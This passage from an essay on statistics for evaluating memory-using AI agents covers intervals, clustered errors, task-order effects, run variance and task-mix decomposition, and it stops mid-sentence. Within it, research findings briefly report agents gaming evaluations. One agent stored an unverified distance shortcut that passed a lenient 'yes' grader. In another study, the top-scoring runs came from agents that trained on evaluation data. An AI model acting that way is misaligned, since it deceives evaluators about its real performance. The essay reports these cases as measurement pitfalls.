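In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a system that revises an agent's harness by studying the agent's earlier successes and failures. They tested it on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. On the 18 tasks they set aside for the final test, the success rate was 72.2% with the best existing harness and 80.6% with theirs. The 8.4-point gain is about one and a half tasks. Half a task is possible because the figures are averages over several runs, though they do not give the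 number of runs.

Huang and colleagues list the lack of confidence intervals and significance tests among their study's limitations. If we treat the first figure as a single run with 13 successes out of 18, its Wilson interval is 49% to 88%, which easily includes the second figure. There were also only five failures to correct, so a paired test with one run of each harness would have given a p-value of 0.06 even if the new harness had solved all 18 tasks.

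The paper's better evidence comes from a test on six other models. Huang and colleagues moved the finished harness to these models without adjusting it, and all six scored 4 to 23 points higher with it than without it. If the harness made no difference, six changes in the same direction would be as unlikely as six coin flips all landing the same way (p = 0.03).

However, all six models attempted the same 18 tasks. Wang separates two kinds of noise in a test score. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Repeated runs average out prediction noise but not data noise. The results from the six models make it likely that the harness helps on these 18 tasks, but they don't show how much it would help on another 18.

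### Why twenty attempts are not twenty tasks

If an evaluator runs each of five tasks four times and counts the attempts as 20 independent results, the binomial model will exaggerate the precision of the success rate, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested succeeded on 34.4% of its attempts at a set of 500 programming tasks. If every attempt had independently had a 34.4% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded five times out of five on about 0.5% of the tasks. It actually did so on 15.5%, because some tasks were easy for it and others nearly impossible.

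The design effect measures the loss of information. With m attempts at each task, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for the same number of separate tasks by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. If ρ is 0, repeated attempts provide as much information as new tasks, and if ρ is 1, they add none. Miller works through a case in which the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, which makes ρ equal to 1/3. Four attempts at each of five tasks then have a design effect of 2, so the 20 results carry as much information as 10 separate tasks. More attempts at the same five tasks can never raise that number above 15.

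This affects the bottom row of the Sophia table. If the 20 results at each time had been four attempts at each of five tasks, with different tasks at the start and the end, they would have given about as much information as ten tasks, on the same assumption. The p-value would then be closer to 0.17 than to 0.02.

Related tasks cause the same problem. The shop's agent may get ten questions about one confusing delivery page, and a single misunderstanding could make it fail them all. For groups like this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, here the average score.) The usual calculation adds up the squared deviation of each result from the average. The clustered version first sums the deviations within each group, then squares the sums:

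SE = (1/n) √(Σ over groups of (Σ within the group of (s − s̄))²)

Here, s is the score on one question and s̄ is the average score. If the scores in a group all deviate from the average in the same direction, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

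The size of the effect depends on how similar the tasks are. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared different ways of choosing 100 school maths problems. The standard deviation of the average score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when there were ten versions of each of ten templates. Programming tasks from the same software project had much less in common than maths problems from the same template. Forty tasks drawn from two projects gave about as precise an average as 26 tasks drawn at random.

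Clustered errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups. Qiu also tried a related method, resampling whole groups to estimate the uncertainty. With two software projects, its 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, because two projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu suggests estimating ρ from earlier results on similar tasks. For a small pilot, the simplest remedy is to average the attempts at each task and count each task once. The extra attempts still make each task's score more precise.

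Even separate tasks are not fully independent when an agent keeps a memory. A single early note can help or hurt the agent on dozens of later tasks, so a second run might produce quite a different curve.

### Reading the whole curve

A trend test uses the order of all the tasks in a stream, whereas comparing the first half with the second ignores the order within each half. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, fails the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th and 8th, and succeeds on the rest. The positions of the successes (4, 6, 7, 9 and 10) add up to 36. There are 252 ways to arrange five successes among ten positions, and in 12 of them the sum is 36 or more. Doubling this to allow for a falling trend gives 24/252, or p = 0.10. For a longer stream, a computer can shuffle the results a few thousand times and count how often the sum is at least as high as the one observed.

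Logistic regression is a common alternative. It fits the equation

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt

where t is a task's position in the stream, and tests whether b is greater than zero. An analyst can add further terms to the equation, for instance for the kind of task. Both tests work best when the improvement is gradual. If an agent learns most of what it can from its first 40 tasks and then levels off, a straight-line trend fitted to 500 tasks may miss the improvement almost entirely.

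Charts of agent performance often show a moving average, such as the success rate over the last ten tasks. Neighbouring points share nine of their ten tasks, so the line moves smoothly and can look like a trend even when the results are random. Forty tasks give 31 points on the chart but only four separate groups of ten. If an agent has a constant 50% chance of success, the success rates of the best and worst of those four groups will differ by about 33 percentage points on average.

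A cumulative average, taken over all the tasks so far, can also mislead. If an agent happens to fail its first three tasks and then succeeds half the time, its cumulative success rate will be about 35% after 10 tasks and 46% after 40. The average keeps rising even though the agent hasn't improved since the fourth task.

Checking the results repeatedly also increases the risk of a false alarm. A test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If the analyst runs it five times as the data accumulate and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance is about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. A company can still look at its dashboard every day if it fixes the date of the test in advance. To be able to stop early, it can use a stricter threshold, such as 1% at each of five checks.

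The choice of start and end points has a similar effect. If we divide the 40 tasks of the agent with a constant 50% chance of success into four blocks of ten, the last block has about a 6% chance of beating the first by 40 percentage points or more. But if the analyst can pick any earlier block and any later one to compare, the chance of finding a rise that large is 24%. Starting at the agent's worst spell also makes a later rise likely, because of regression to the mean.

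Huang and colleagues avoided one form of this mistake. Their harness scored 83.3% on the 18 test tasks partway through its development, but they reported 80.6%, the score of the version they had selected using a separate set of tasks. Sun and colleagues don't say how long they planned to run their deployment. Their introduction describes 24 hours, but their chart runs to 36. This may only be a writing error, but a reader can't rule out that they continued the run until the numbers looked good.

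Writing down the analysis before collecting the data removes these doubts. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of long-term memory in agents, did this for one of its methods. The plan specified exact McNemar tests and defined success as a reduction in harmful results of at least 10 points, with p below 0.05, and a loss of no more than 3 points of accuracy. The shop could do the same in a sentence, by stating that it will ask the agent its 30 questions on day 1 and day 14 and test the difference once.

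## Would a second run or a different task order give the same curve?

An agent that learns from its own attempts would probably produce a different curve if it started again, even with the same model, website and questions. Suppose the shop ran its pilot twice. In the first run, the agent happens to open the full order history on day 1, answers correctly and writes a useful note. In the second, it looks only at the short table, concludes that the shop deletes old orders, and writes that down. Two weeks later, the first agent answers every question about old orders and the second declines them all. The runs differed by one choice on the first day, but each agent then relied on the resulting note for every later question of the same kind.

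Task order, like luck, can change an agent's results. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) estimates the reliability of an agent's skills from the number of successes S in n attempts. Shuffling a fixed set of results cannot change S or n, so the estimate does not depend on their order. But early results can lead the system to change its skills, which affects its results on later tasks, so running the tasks in a different order can produce a different set of results.

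A textbook model called Pólya's urn shows how much such a loop can amplify early luck. An agent starts with one good note and one bad one. On each task it picks a note at random, uses it, and adds another of the same kind. After 40 tasks, it is equally likely to have added any number of good notes from 0 to 40. By contrast, 40 tosses of a fair coin give between 14 and 26 heads about 96% of the time. The share of good notes soon settles within each run, so every curve looks stable, but different runs settle at different levels. Real agents have some protection, because a bad note often leads to a failure that the agent may notice.

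### Why more tasks cannot replace more runs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the underlying success rate from one run to another, and let v be the variance of a single task's result around its own run's rate. If an evaluator averages R runs of n tasks each, the variance of the average is roughly

(σ² + v/n)/R

Adding runs shrinks both terms, not just v/n as adding tasks does. Suppose half of all runs produce the good note and succeed on 70% of tasks, while the other half produce the bad note and succeed on 50%, so σ is 10 points. The score from one run of 40 tasks then has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, and extending that run to 1,000 tasks reduces it only to 10.1. Averaging five runs of 40 tasks reduces it to 5.6 with a fifth as many tasks, but doesn't measure performance after the 40th task.

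How much this matters depends on the claim. If the shop wants to know whether its current agent has improved over the past two weeks, it should study that agent, and more tasks will help. If a developer claims that a memory method makes agents better, each run counts as one observation, however many tasks it contains. The same is true for the shop if it plans to start a fresh copy of the agent on another website.

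### The Salesforce re-evaluation

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce measured this variation for *Agent Workflow Memory* and *ReasoningBank*. They ran each method three times on each of three benchmarks: WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 web tasks that involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). The agents used GPT-5-mini. After each task, the memory-writing model received the true outcome, so mistakes by an automated judge could not add to the variation.

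Even without memory, the best of the three runs scored 4.4 points above the worst on 180 WebArena tasks set on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The gap was 7.8 points with *ReasoningBank* and 2.8 with *Agent Workflow Memory*. Comparing each of the two memories with no memory on the three benchmarks' 12 groups of tasks gives 24 comparisons. The standard deviation across runs was larger with memory in 17 of the 24, and more than 50% larger in 11.

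Three runs are very few for measuring a spread. Even if memory had no effect on the spread and scores followed a normal distribution, we would expect it to increase by more than 50% in about seven of the 24 cases by chance. Results with other models also support the idea that memory increases variation less strongly. *ReasoningBank* increased the standard deviation in seven of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But runs differed considerably with every model, by as much as 13 points on one group of tasks, so a single run is a poor guide whether or not memory adds to the variation.

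Across all of WebArena, *ReasoningBank* raised the average score from 54.8% without memory to 56.3%. Ye and colleagues applied Welch's t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the spread of scores across runs, and found p = 0.23 for the 1.5-point gain. After three more runs of each version, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. *Agent Workflow Memory* scored 54.1%, slightly below the agent without memory.

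The extra runs also widened the gaps between the best and worst runs. On the shopping tasks, *ReasoningBank*'s gap grew from 3.2 points with three runs to 8.0 with six. A gap tends to grow as runs are added, because each one is another chance of an extreme score. If scores are normally distributed, the gap is on average about 50% larger for six runs than for three, so gaps are comparable only between sets with the same number of runs.

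### A hidden curriculum

Most earlier studies gave agents the WebArena tasks in numerical order. The people who wrote the tasks may have started with simple ones. In two of the three sets of tasks that Ye and colleagues plotted, the memory-free agent's success rate began at around 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. An agent that keeps notes therefore takes its first ones mostly from attempts that worked. To test whether this mattered, the team also ran both methods in two random orders, again three times each. The table gives average success rates in percent.

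| Benchmark and memory | Default order | First shuffle | Second shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, *Agent Workflow Memory* | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, *ReasoningBank* | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, *Agent Workflow Memory* | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| VisualWebArena, *ReasoningBank* | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |

The agent without memory scored 54.8% on WebArena and 54.9% on VisualWebArena. On WebArena, *ReasoningBank* scored 1.5 points higher than that agent in the default task order but an average of 4.5 points lower in the shuffled orders. Its score fell most on the GitLab tasks, from 59% to about 46%. On VisualWebArena, though, it did slightly better in the shuffled orders than in the default one. With the two other models, *ReasoningBank* also scored below the memory-free agent on WebArena in the first shuffled order, by 3.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and about one point with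 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Evo-Memory* reports that agents succeeded more often when they started with the hard tasks. Wei and colleagues used two text simulations, one with 134 household tasks and one with 90 science tasks, and arranged each set from easy to hard and then from hard to easy. They tested a simple memory called ExpRAG, which adds similar past attempts to the prompt. Its average success rate was 57% when the easy tasks came first and 69% when the hard ones did. ReMem, which also lets the agent discard unhelpful notes while it works, averaged 77% and 81%, respectively. Wei and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more that it can use on other tasks when it succeeds at hard ones.

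They don't report how much scores varied across repeated runs. With so few tasks, ReMem's difference of four points could easily be chance. ExpRAG's difference is harder to attribute to chance, since its score rose by 10 points in one simulation and 14 in the other. The result doesn't contradict the Salesforce one, because Ye and colleagues used different tasks and compared an easy-to-hard order with random orders, not with its reverse. The two results don't establish a general rule about which order is best.

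Besides changing the order of difficulty, a shuffle can separate similar tasks that used to follow one another. In *LifeMem* (2026), an agent using GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1 when tasks from the same scenario came together and 39.6 when they came in random order. The system recovered about 45% of this loss by holding back new transcripts and adding them to memory in batches of five related ones. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) found the opposite for a model that predicts what an agent will observe next. On household tasks, its accuracy was 38.0% with similar tasks grouped and 42.4% with the tasks shuffled. The same study's runs without memory serve as a control, and their accuracy varied by at most 1.6 points across three task orders on each of the six benchmarks.

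Order effects can be far larger than this. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks in three random orders. On customer-service tasks for a phone company, GPT-5.4 with a memory called A-Mem averaged 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 36.2 points, so its best and worst scores must be more than 60 points apart. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 with *ReasoningBank* scored 90.0% in all three orders. The paper reports no spread for agents without memory, so it isn't clear how much of the 36 points the memory caused.

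Other results changed little when the tasks were reordered. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) repeated part of its study with the tasks reshuffled. Skills that the agent stored as text after each whole task lowered its success rate by 1.3 points in the first order and 1.6 in the second. Skills stored as code lowered it by 8.6 and 6.9 points. When *Bayesian-Agent* reordered its tasks, its total changed by one success in 80. Order may well not matter for a given agent, but its developer has to try at least one other order to know.

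### How a shortcut spread through the notes

To understand why runs of the same method diverged, Ye and colleagues read many of the notes that *ReasoningBank* had written. One task on WebArena's map website asked whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The site's route planner did not always load, and the agent instead took the coordinates of both places from the page's URL and used the haversine formula to calculate the straight-line distance. It added about 30% for bends in the road, estimated the driving time and answered yes. The grader checked only for the word "yes", so the attempt counted as a success, and the agent stored the shortcut for later use.

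The note then influenced the answers to other questions about travel times. The shortcut entered memory at different points in different runs, and the harness retrieved it more often when it entered earlier. This resembles Pólya's urn, and it may help explain why the gap between the best and worst runs on map tasks was 2.8 points without memory and 8.3 with *ReasoningBank*.

Other notes contained advice that the agent could not follow. Some of it was to use an API, a direct connection between programs, although the agent could only operate a browser. Some was to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so the agent could end up waiting until it ran out of time. The model that wrote the notes had no description of these limits, so this advice looked sensible.

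Ye and colleagues therefore gave the memory-writing model the grading criteria and results, the browser's error messages, and an instruction to avoid strategies that the environment did not support. The agent did not see the criteria while working. These additions raised *ReasoningBank*'s WebArena score from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. The team calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. Both scores remained below the 54.8% that the agent scored without memory, and the cause of the remaining loss is unknown. A live shop could supply the error messages and the instruction, but it would rarely have grading criteria for each customer's question.

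### How many runs are enough?

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied variation between runs with far more repetition. In each run, a coding agent had up to 40 experiments to improve a program that predicts late flights. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.715. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. No memory passed from one run to the next, so the results show how much agents vary when they carry no experience between tasks.

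After the researchers excluded runs that broke the rules, the typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107. That is more than the 0.0095 between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When they compared the average of three runs of one pairing with three of another on the same model, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28–44% of the time. To estimate how many runs each side of a comparison needs for 80% power, they used the approximation

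R = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference to detect)²

For the largest differences they saw between agents on the same model, this gave between 39 and 113 runs of each.

For the Salesforce experiment, the same formula gives a more manageable number, about 12 runs of each version. This assumes a standard deviation between runs of about 1.2 points, which is implied by the experiment's gain of 1.4 points with a p-value of 0.07 from six runs of each version. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 for a run through all 812 WebArena tasks without memory and expected memory to add little to the cost, so the 24 runs would cost roughly $600. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) comes close to this number, with ten complete runs of its main conditions on a stream of abstract puzzles. The agent without memory averaged 38.6%, with a standard deviation of 3.6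 points, and an agent that kept its raw transcripts beat it by much more than the runs varied.

Researchers who do several runs should report all of them, because the best one can be far from typical. In the flight task, keeping the best of three rule-abiding attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka gained by switching to a larger model. Keeping the best attempt is a good way to obtain a program, but its score overstates how well the agent usually does. The seven highest scores among all 312 runs came from agents that broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, so an unusually good run is a reason to read the transcripts.

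Averages can also hide occasional bad runs. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents learn one kind of trading task, then three other kinds, and tested them again on the first. Performance fell in 20.8% of the learning sequences with a method called SkillOpt, and in 23.6% with an agent that stored nothing. But the average loss in the worst tenth of cases was about 70% larger with SkillOpt. If one run in ten goes badly wrong, three runs have a 73% chance of including no bad ones, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

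### When there is only one live run

The shop can save its customers' questions and give them to fresh copies of the agent afterwards, even though Ye and colleagues describe a real deployment as a "single, irreversible run". It could follow *EASE* (2026), which ran an agent through the same 120 household tasks in six different orders, starting with an empty memory each time. At the Salesforce team's price of about three cents a task, six replays of 120 questions would cost around $22, plus the cost of checking the answers.

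For the replays, the shop needs the same version of the model and a test copy of its website that it can reset before each run, so that a refund issued in one replay does not affect the next. Some live questions can't be replayed, for instance those where the agent had to ask the customer something, because nobody knows how the customer would have answered a different question. The shop should run at least one replay in the original order, since real questions often arrive in clusters that a shuffle would break up.

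Running the original order several times shows how much of the variation comes from the model's randomness. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) measured the effects of task order and the model's sampling separately for its agent on household tasks. The standard deviation was 1.8 points from task order and 1.1 from sampling, so order accounted for about three quarters of their combined variance.

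The shop can also compare the memories that the replays produce. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) gave agents the same training tasks in several orders, froze each final memory and tested it on one fixed set of programming problems. Scores varied noticeably with task order for methods that accepted every proposed change to memory. A filter that rejected some of the changes raised the scores and brought them closer together. The shop could use its 30 questions with known answers as the fixed set, as long as none of them appear in the replays.

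If the shop cannot build a test copy of the site, it can start several agents at once and divide the live questions among them at random. With 120 questions, four agents with separate memories would give four runs of 30. Each agent would get only a quarter of the experience, so a memory that starts to help after 40 questions would seem useless in all four runs.

With either approach, the shop should publish every run's curve along with the average and standard deviation. The usual 95% interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three runs but only 1.05 with six, so the three extra runs are well worth doing. Suppose six replays score 52%, 55%, 57%, 58%, 61% and 65%. The average is 58%, with an interval from 53% to 63%. Someone about to start one new copy of the agent needs the range for the next single run on the same questions, which is much wider, from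 about 45% to 71%.

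## Did the agent get better, or did the task mix get easier?

Replaying a fixed set of questions keeps the tasks the same from run to run, but in a live pilot the task mix can change, as it did when the shop's sale brought in more easy questions. Suppose the agent correctly answers 90% of questions about deliveries and 30% of questions about account history. Deliveries make up 60% of the questions in the first week and, during the sale, 85% in the second. The overall success rates are

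Week 1: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 30% = 66%

Week 2: 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 30% = 81%

The rate rises by 15 points, although the agent answers neither kind of question any better than before.

### Splitting a change into two parts

Demographers have long had the same problem with death rates, since a country can have a high death rate just because its people are old. In 1955, the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference between two rates into a part due to the make-up of the groups and a part due to different rates within each category. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2023), in *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa*, give the formula. In the terms of an agent pilot, let w₁ₖ and w₂ₖ be the shares of task type k in the two periods, and r₁ₖ and r₂ₖ the agent's success rates on that type. The change in the overall rate is

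Σ (w₂ₖ − w₁ₖ) × (r₁ₖ + r₂ₖ)/2 + Σ (r₂ₖ − r₁ₖ) × (w₁ₖ + w₂ₖ)/2

The left sum is the mix part, and the right sum is the within-type part. For the shop, the mix part is 0.25 × 90 − 0.25 × 30 = 15 points. The within-type part is zero because neither success rate changed.

A harder mix can hide real learning. Suppose the share of delivery questions falls from 60% to 35% and success on them stays at 90%, while the agent's notes raise its success on account questions from 30% to 50%. The overall rate goes from 66% to 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 50% = 64%, so the agent seems slightly worse. The mix part is −0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 40 = −12.5 points, and the within-type part is 20 × (0.40 + 0.65)/2 = 10.5 points.

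The 10.5 points depend on which week's mix of questions supplies the weights. Account questions made up 40% of the first week and 65% of the second, so a 20-point gain on them adds 8 points to the overall score with the first week's mix and 13 with the second's. Kitagawa's formula averages the two. If the agent had no useful notes in the first week and nothing else changed, the experience effect in the second week is 13 points, because an agent without memory would have scored 51% on that week's questions. A company that wants to know how much the notes help with its current work should therefore use the current mix.

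The method needs only the share and success rate of each task type, so anyone can apply it to a published table without seeing the individual tasks. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that it gives the same answer as a particular linear regression, which is easier to use when tasks differ in several ways. Neither version shows what caused the within-type part of the change. A better model or a more lenient grader would raise the success rate within each type just as learning would.

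In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed changes that a software project's maintainers can accept or reject) from five coding agents. The acceptance rate for one agent, Devin, rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while the share of its pull requests that added new features grew by 9.8 percentage points. Across all five agents, maintainers accepted 66.1% of new features, 82.1% of documentation and 84.0% of routine chores. Pinna and colleagues suggest that Devin's work got harder and that the trend may understate its improvement.

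If every additional feature replaced a chore, the shift would have lowered the acceptance rate by 0.098 × 17.9, or less than two points. The shift might have raised the rate if features replaced some of Devin's bug fixes, because maintainers accepted only 45.6% of those. Either way, the growth in features explains very little of the 20-point rise. But a "feature" can be anything from a new button to a new subsystem, so the mix of tasks within that category could also have changed. Pinna and colleagues list model updates and users learning to work with the agent as other possible causes of the rise.

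### Reporting by tier and reweighting

The simplest correction is to report the success rate separately for each task type or difficulty tier. This assumes that the tasks within each group are about equally hard in both periods, and it quickly leaves too little data in each group. With 20 questions a week, the shop would have eight account questions in the first week and only three in the second. One more correct answer in the second week would raise that week's success rate on account questions by 33 percentage points.

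With enough data, researchers can compare success rates within narrowly defined tasks. Anthropic (2026), in the "Learning curves" edition of its *Economic Index*, compared people who had used its chatbot, Claude, for at least six months with newer users. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude itself. The gap fell to about 3 points when the two groups were compared within the same narrow tasks, so differences in the tasks accounted for some of it. After further adjustment for the model, the kind of use and the country, the gap was about 4 points.

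Reweighting, which demographers call standardisation, combines the tiers into a single figure. The analyst chooses a fixed mix and calculates what the overall rate in each period would have been with that mix. With equal numbers of delivery and account questions, the agent in the sale example scores 60% in both weeks. In the example with the harder mix, its score rises from 60% to 70%.

The analyst should choose the mix before seeing the results. If the agent gets better at delivery questions and worse at account questions, the mix can determine whether its overall score rises or falls. The shop could use the proportions from the year before the pilot.

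Reweighting also requires some tasks of every type in both periods, and it magnifies the noise from rare types. In the second week of the sale, 3 of the 20 tasks are account questions, but reweighting to the first week's mix gives them 40% of the weight, which raises the standard error of the score from about 7 points to 11.

The task mix also affects what an agent with a memory learns. Two weeks of mostly delivery questions give it plenty of practice at those and little at anything else. Reweighting estimates how the agent would score on a different mix with its current notes, but not which notes it would have written if it had met that mix from the start.

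### Putting different tasks on one scale

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, give each task its own difficulty instead of sorting tasks into tiers. The simplest, the Rasch model, is

logit P = θₜ − bⱼ

where P is the chance of success, θₜ is the agent's ability at time t and bⱼ is the difficulty of task j. The logit of P is ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero when P is 50%. An agent therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If the agent's ability rises by 0.85, its chance of success goes from 30% to 50% on a hard task, but only from 90% to about 95% on an easy one.

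*CWE-bench* (2026), a test of agents' software security skills, fitted this model to 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times each. Because the agents all did the same tasks, their estimated abilities had the same order as their plain success rates. The model also placed agents and tasks on a common scale. For example, 66 tasks had a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so the model predicts that this agent will usually fail them. A company that asks its agent the same 30 questions at the start and end of a pilot can likewise rely on the plain success rate.

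The model becomes useful when the tasks differ between periods, but it then needs a link between the periods. Suppose the agent answers 60% of the questions correctly in week 1 and 75% in week 2, and no question appears in both. If all the questions within a week are treated as equally hard, the logit of the agent's success rate rises by 0.69. The agent's ability may have risen by 0.69, the difficulty may have fallen by 0.69, or each may account for part of the change. These explanations fit the data equally well no matter how many questions each week has, because adding the same number to θ and to every b in week 2 leaves the predictions unchanged.

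Using the same tasks in both periods solves this problem, as long as they stay equally hard. Any change in the agent's success on them must then come from its ability, θ. The agent should take these tests with its memory frozen.

A memory-free copy of the agent can provide the link instead. The copy attempts both weeks' questions, and if the model and the website stay the same, its ability stays the same too. Suppose the copy scores 60% in week 1 and 70% in week 2. Its logit has risen by 0.44, which must be due to easier questions. The remaining 0.25 of the agent's rise is a gain in ability, which adds 5 percentage points to its score on the second week's questions.

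*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits the same kind of model to records in which many agents have attempted only some of the tasks. It sets the agents' average ability to zero to anchor the scale. Given a random successful attempt and a random failed one, the fitted model predicts a higher chance of success for the successful attempt about 94% of the time. But the paper warns that a task's estimated difficulty also reflects other things, such as how strict its grader is and how familiar the task is. If the shop's account questions become easier for the agent because it has notes about them, the model may record this as lower difficulty instead of higher ability.

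Using a single number for ability is also a strong assumption. A note about order histories helps only with questions about order histories. If the tasks common to both weeks are all about deliveries, the model will show no gain. If they are all about order histories, it will wrongly predict that the agent has improved on deliveries too. The common tasks should therefore cover the whole range of the agent's work. *Position* (2025) points out that ability in these models is defined by the chosen equation and should not be confused with observed accuracy. The shop should report its agent's success rate as well as θ.

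The Rasch model also assumes that results on different tasks are independent, given ability and difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item-response models for AI benchmarks but cautions that this assumption can fail on them. An agent's notes link its results on different tasks, so the estimates will look more precise than they are.

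### Measuring difficulty without measuring the agent

All these corrections need a measure of difficulty that doesn't change as the agent learns, so the agent's own failure rate is a poor choice. Suppose the shop's first questions about gift cards arrive in week 2, when the agent already has notes on a similar topic. It answers most of them correctly, the shop labels them easy, and the benefit of the notes is mistaken for an easier task mix. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) objects to average failure rates for a similar reason in comparisons between models, and argues that a task's difficulty should depend on how capable the models that failed it are, as well as on how many failed.

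The number of steps the agent takes causes a subtler problem. In this example, the agent attempts the same 30 tasks early and late in a pilot. It succeeds on the same 17 tasks both times, but takes fewer steps on the medium ones the second time.

| Tasks | Successes | Steps, early | Steps, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 medium | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| 10 long | 2 | 20 | 20 |

If "hard" means more than eight steps, the early success rates are 90% on easy tasks and 40% on hard ones (8 out of 20). Once the agent becomes efficient enough to finish the medium tasks in eight steps or fewer, they count as easy, and the rates fall to 75% on easy tasks (15 out of 20) and 20% on hard ones. Both rates could also rise without any additional successes. If a redesign of the website then lengthened the medium tasks from 7 steps to 12, success would rise from 75% to 90% on easy tasks and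 from 20% to 40% on hard ones. Sun and colleagues based Sophia's tiers on numbers of steps, so the tiers could have the same problem unless each task's tier was fixed in advance.

Doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, an article on lung cancer surgery, explains that when surgeons examine lymph nodes more thoroughly, they find cancer in the nodes of some patients who would otherwise have counted as node-negative. These patients have worse prospects than the rest of the node-negative group but better prospects than most of the node-positive group. Moving them to the node-positive group raises average survival in both groups, even though nobody lives longer and survival across all patients is unchanged. Similarly, the agent's overall score on the 30 tasks stays at 57% wherever the boundary between the tiers falls.

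Another drawback of counting steps is that failed attempts are often long. An agent that gets lost on a simple task may keep going until it reaches its step limit. The task then counts as hard because the agent failed, so the hard tier has a low success rate because of how it is defined.

Alternatively, a person can rate each task's difficulty before the agent tries it, or later from the request alone, without knowing the result. The time a person would need to do the task seems to be a reasonable guide. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites research that found that task difficulty in item-response models rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. On that pattern, going from a 15-minute task to a half-hour task adds as much difficulty as going from a half-hour task to an hour-long one. Researchers have also predicted a task's difficulty from its text, without any record of attempts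 at it.

The other option is to run a memory-free copy on every task and rank the tasks by how often it succeeds. This measures difficulty for the model, which may differ from difficulty for people. A few attempts per task give only a rough ranking. With four attempts, for example, the copy will succeed every time on about one in 16 of the tasks where it has a 50% chance. If the shop also wants to compare the agent's score with the copy's, it should use fresh attempts by the copy to avoid regression to the mean.

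### An agent that chooses its own tasks

The task mix is especially likely to change when an agent chooses its own work. Bob is an autonomous agent that runs on gptme and other harnesses. It writes code, plans and articles, and publishes a blog about its own performance. In the March 2026 post *Five Months of Data*, Bob (2026) analysed 1,860 of its sessions and reported that its self-improvement system worked. The average score per session rose from 0.293 in October 2025 to 0.602 in February, then fell to 0.510 in the first days of March. Bob gave a correlation of r = 0.819 between time and score and called the trend "a real signal".

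The correlation (r = 0.819) is weaker evidence than the 1,860 sessions make it seem. It probably describes six monthly averages, since the scores of single sessions vary too much to follow the calendar so closely. With six points, its p-value is just under 0.05. The six averages in the post give a correlation of about 0.90, so the calculation may have used slightly different data.

The trend need not come from learning, because the scores depend heavily on the type of work and on the model. Sessions of strategic work averaged 0.538 and coding sessions 0.346. Sessions with Claude Opus, the stronger of the two main models, averaged 0.531, against 0.327 with Claude Sonnet. A program called CASCADE chooses the type of work and favours types that have scored well in the past. We would expect Bob's average score to rise as CASCADE chose high-scoring types more often, even if Bob never got better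 at any of them.

The post doesn't break down the types of work or the models by month, so readers can't calculate how much of the rise between October and March came from changes in the mix. If, hypothetically, the share of strategic sessions rose from 20% to 60% and the share of coding sessions fell by the same amount, the average would rise by about 0.08. A shift of the same size from Sonnet to Opus would add another 0.08 if the two effects were additive. Together they would account for almost three quarters of the rise.

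Choosing better work may itself be a kind of learning, just as an employee becomes more useful by learning which projects are worth doing. Showing this in an agent requires a score that measures the value of different kinds of work fairly. Bob (2026), in *When Your Best Metric Lies*, compared several ways of scoring 200 sessions. When a session scored 1 for producing anything and 0 otherwise, work on infrastructure, such as servers and deployment, averaged 0.771 and strategic work averaged 0.706. With a formula that also counted outputs and deducted points for setbacks, infrastructure fell to 0.390 and strategic work to 0.618. Because the ranking reversed when the formula changed, an agent could not learn from these scores which work is more valuable.

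*Five Months of Data* defends its scoring formula with a correlation of 0.939 between a session's score and its number of deliverables, such as commits, articles and design documents. But the formula is

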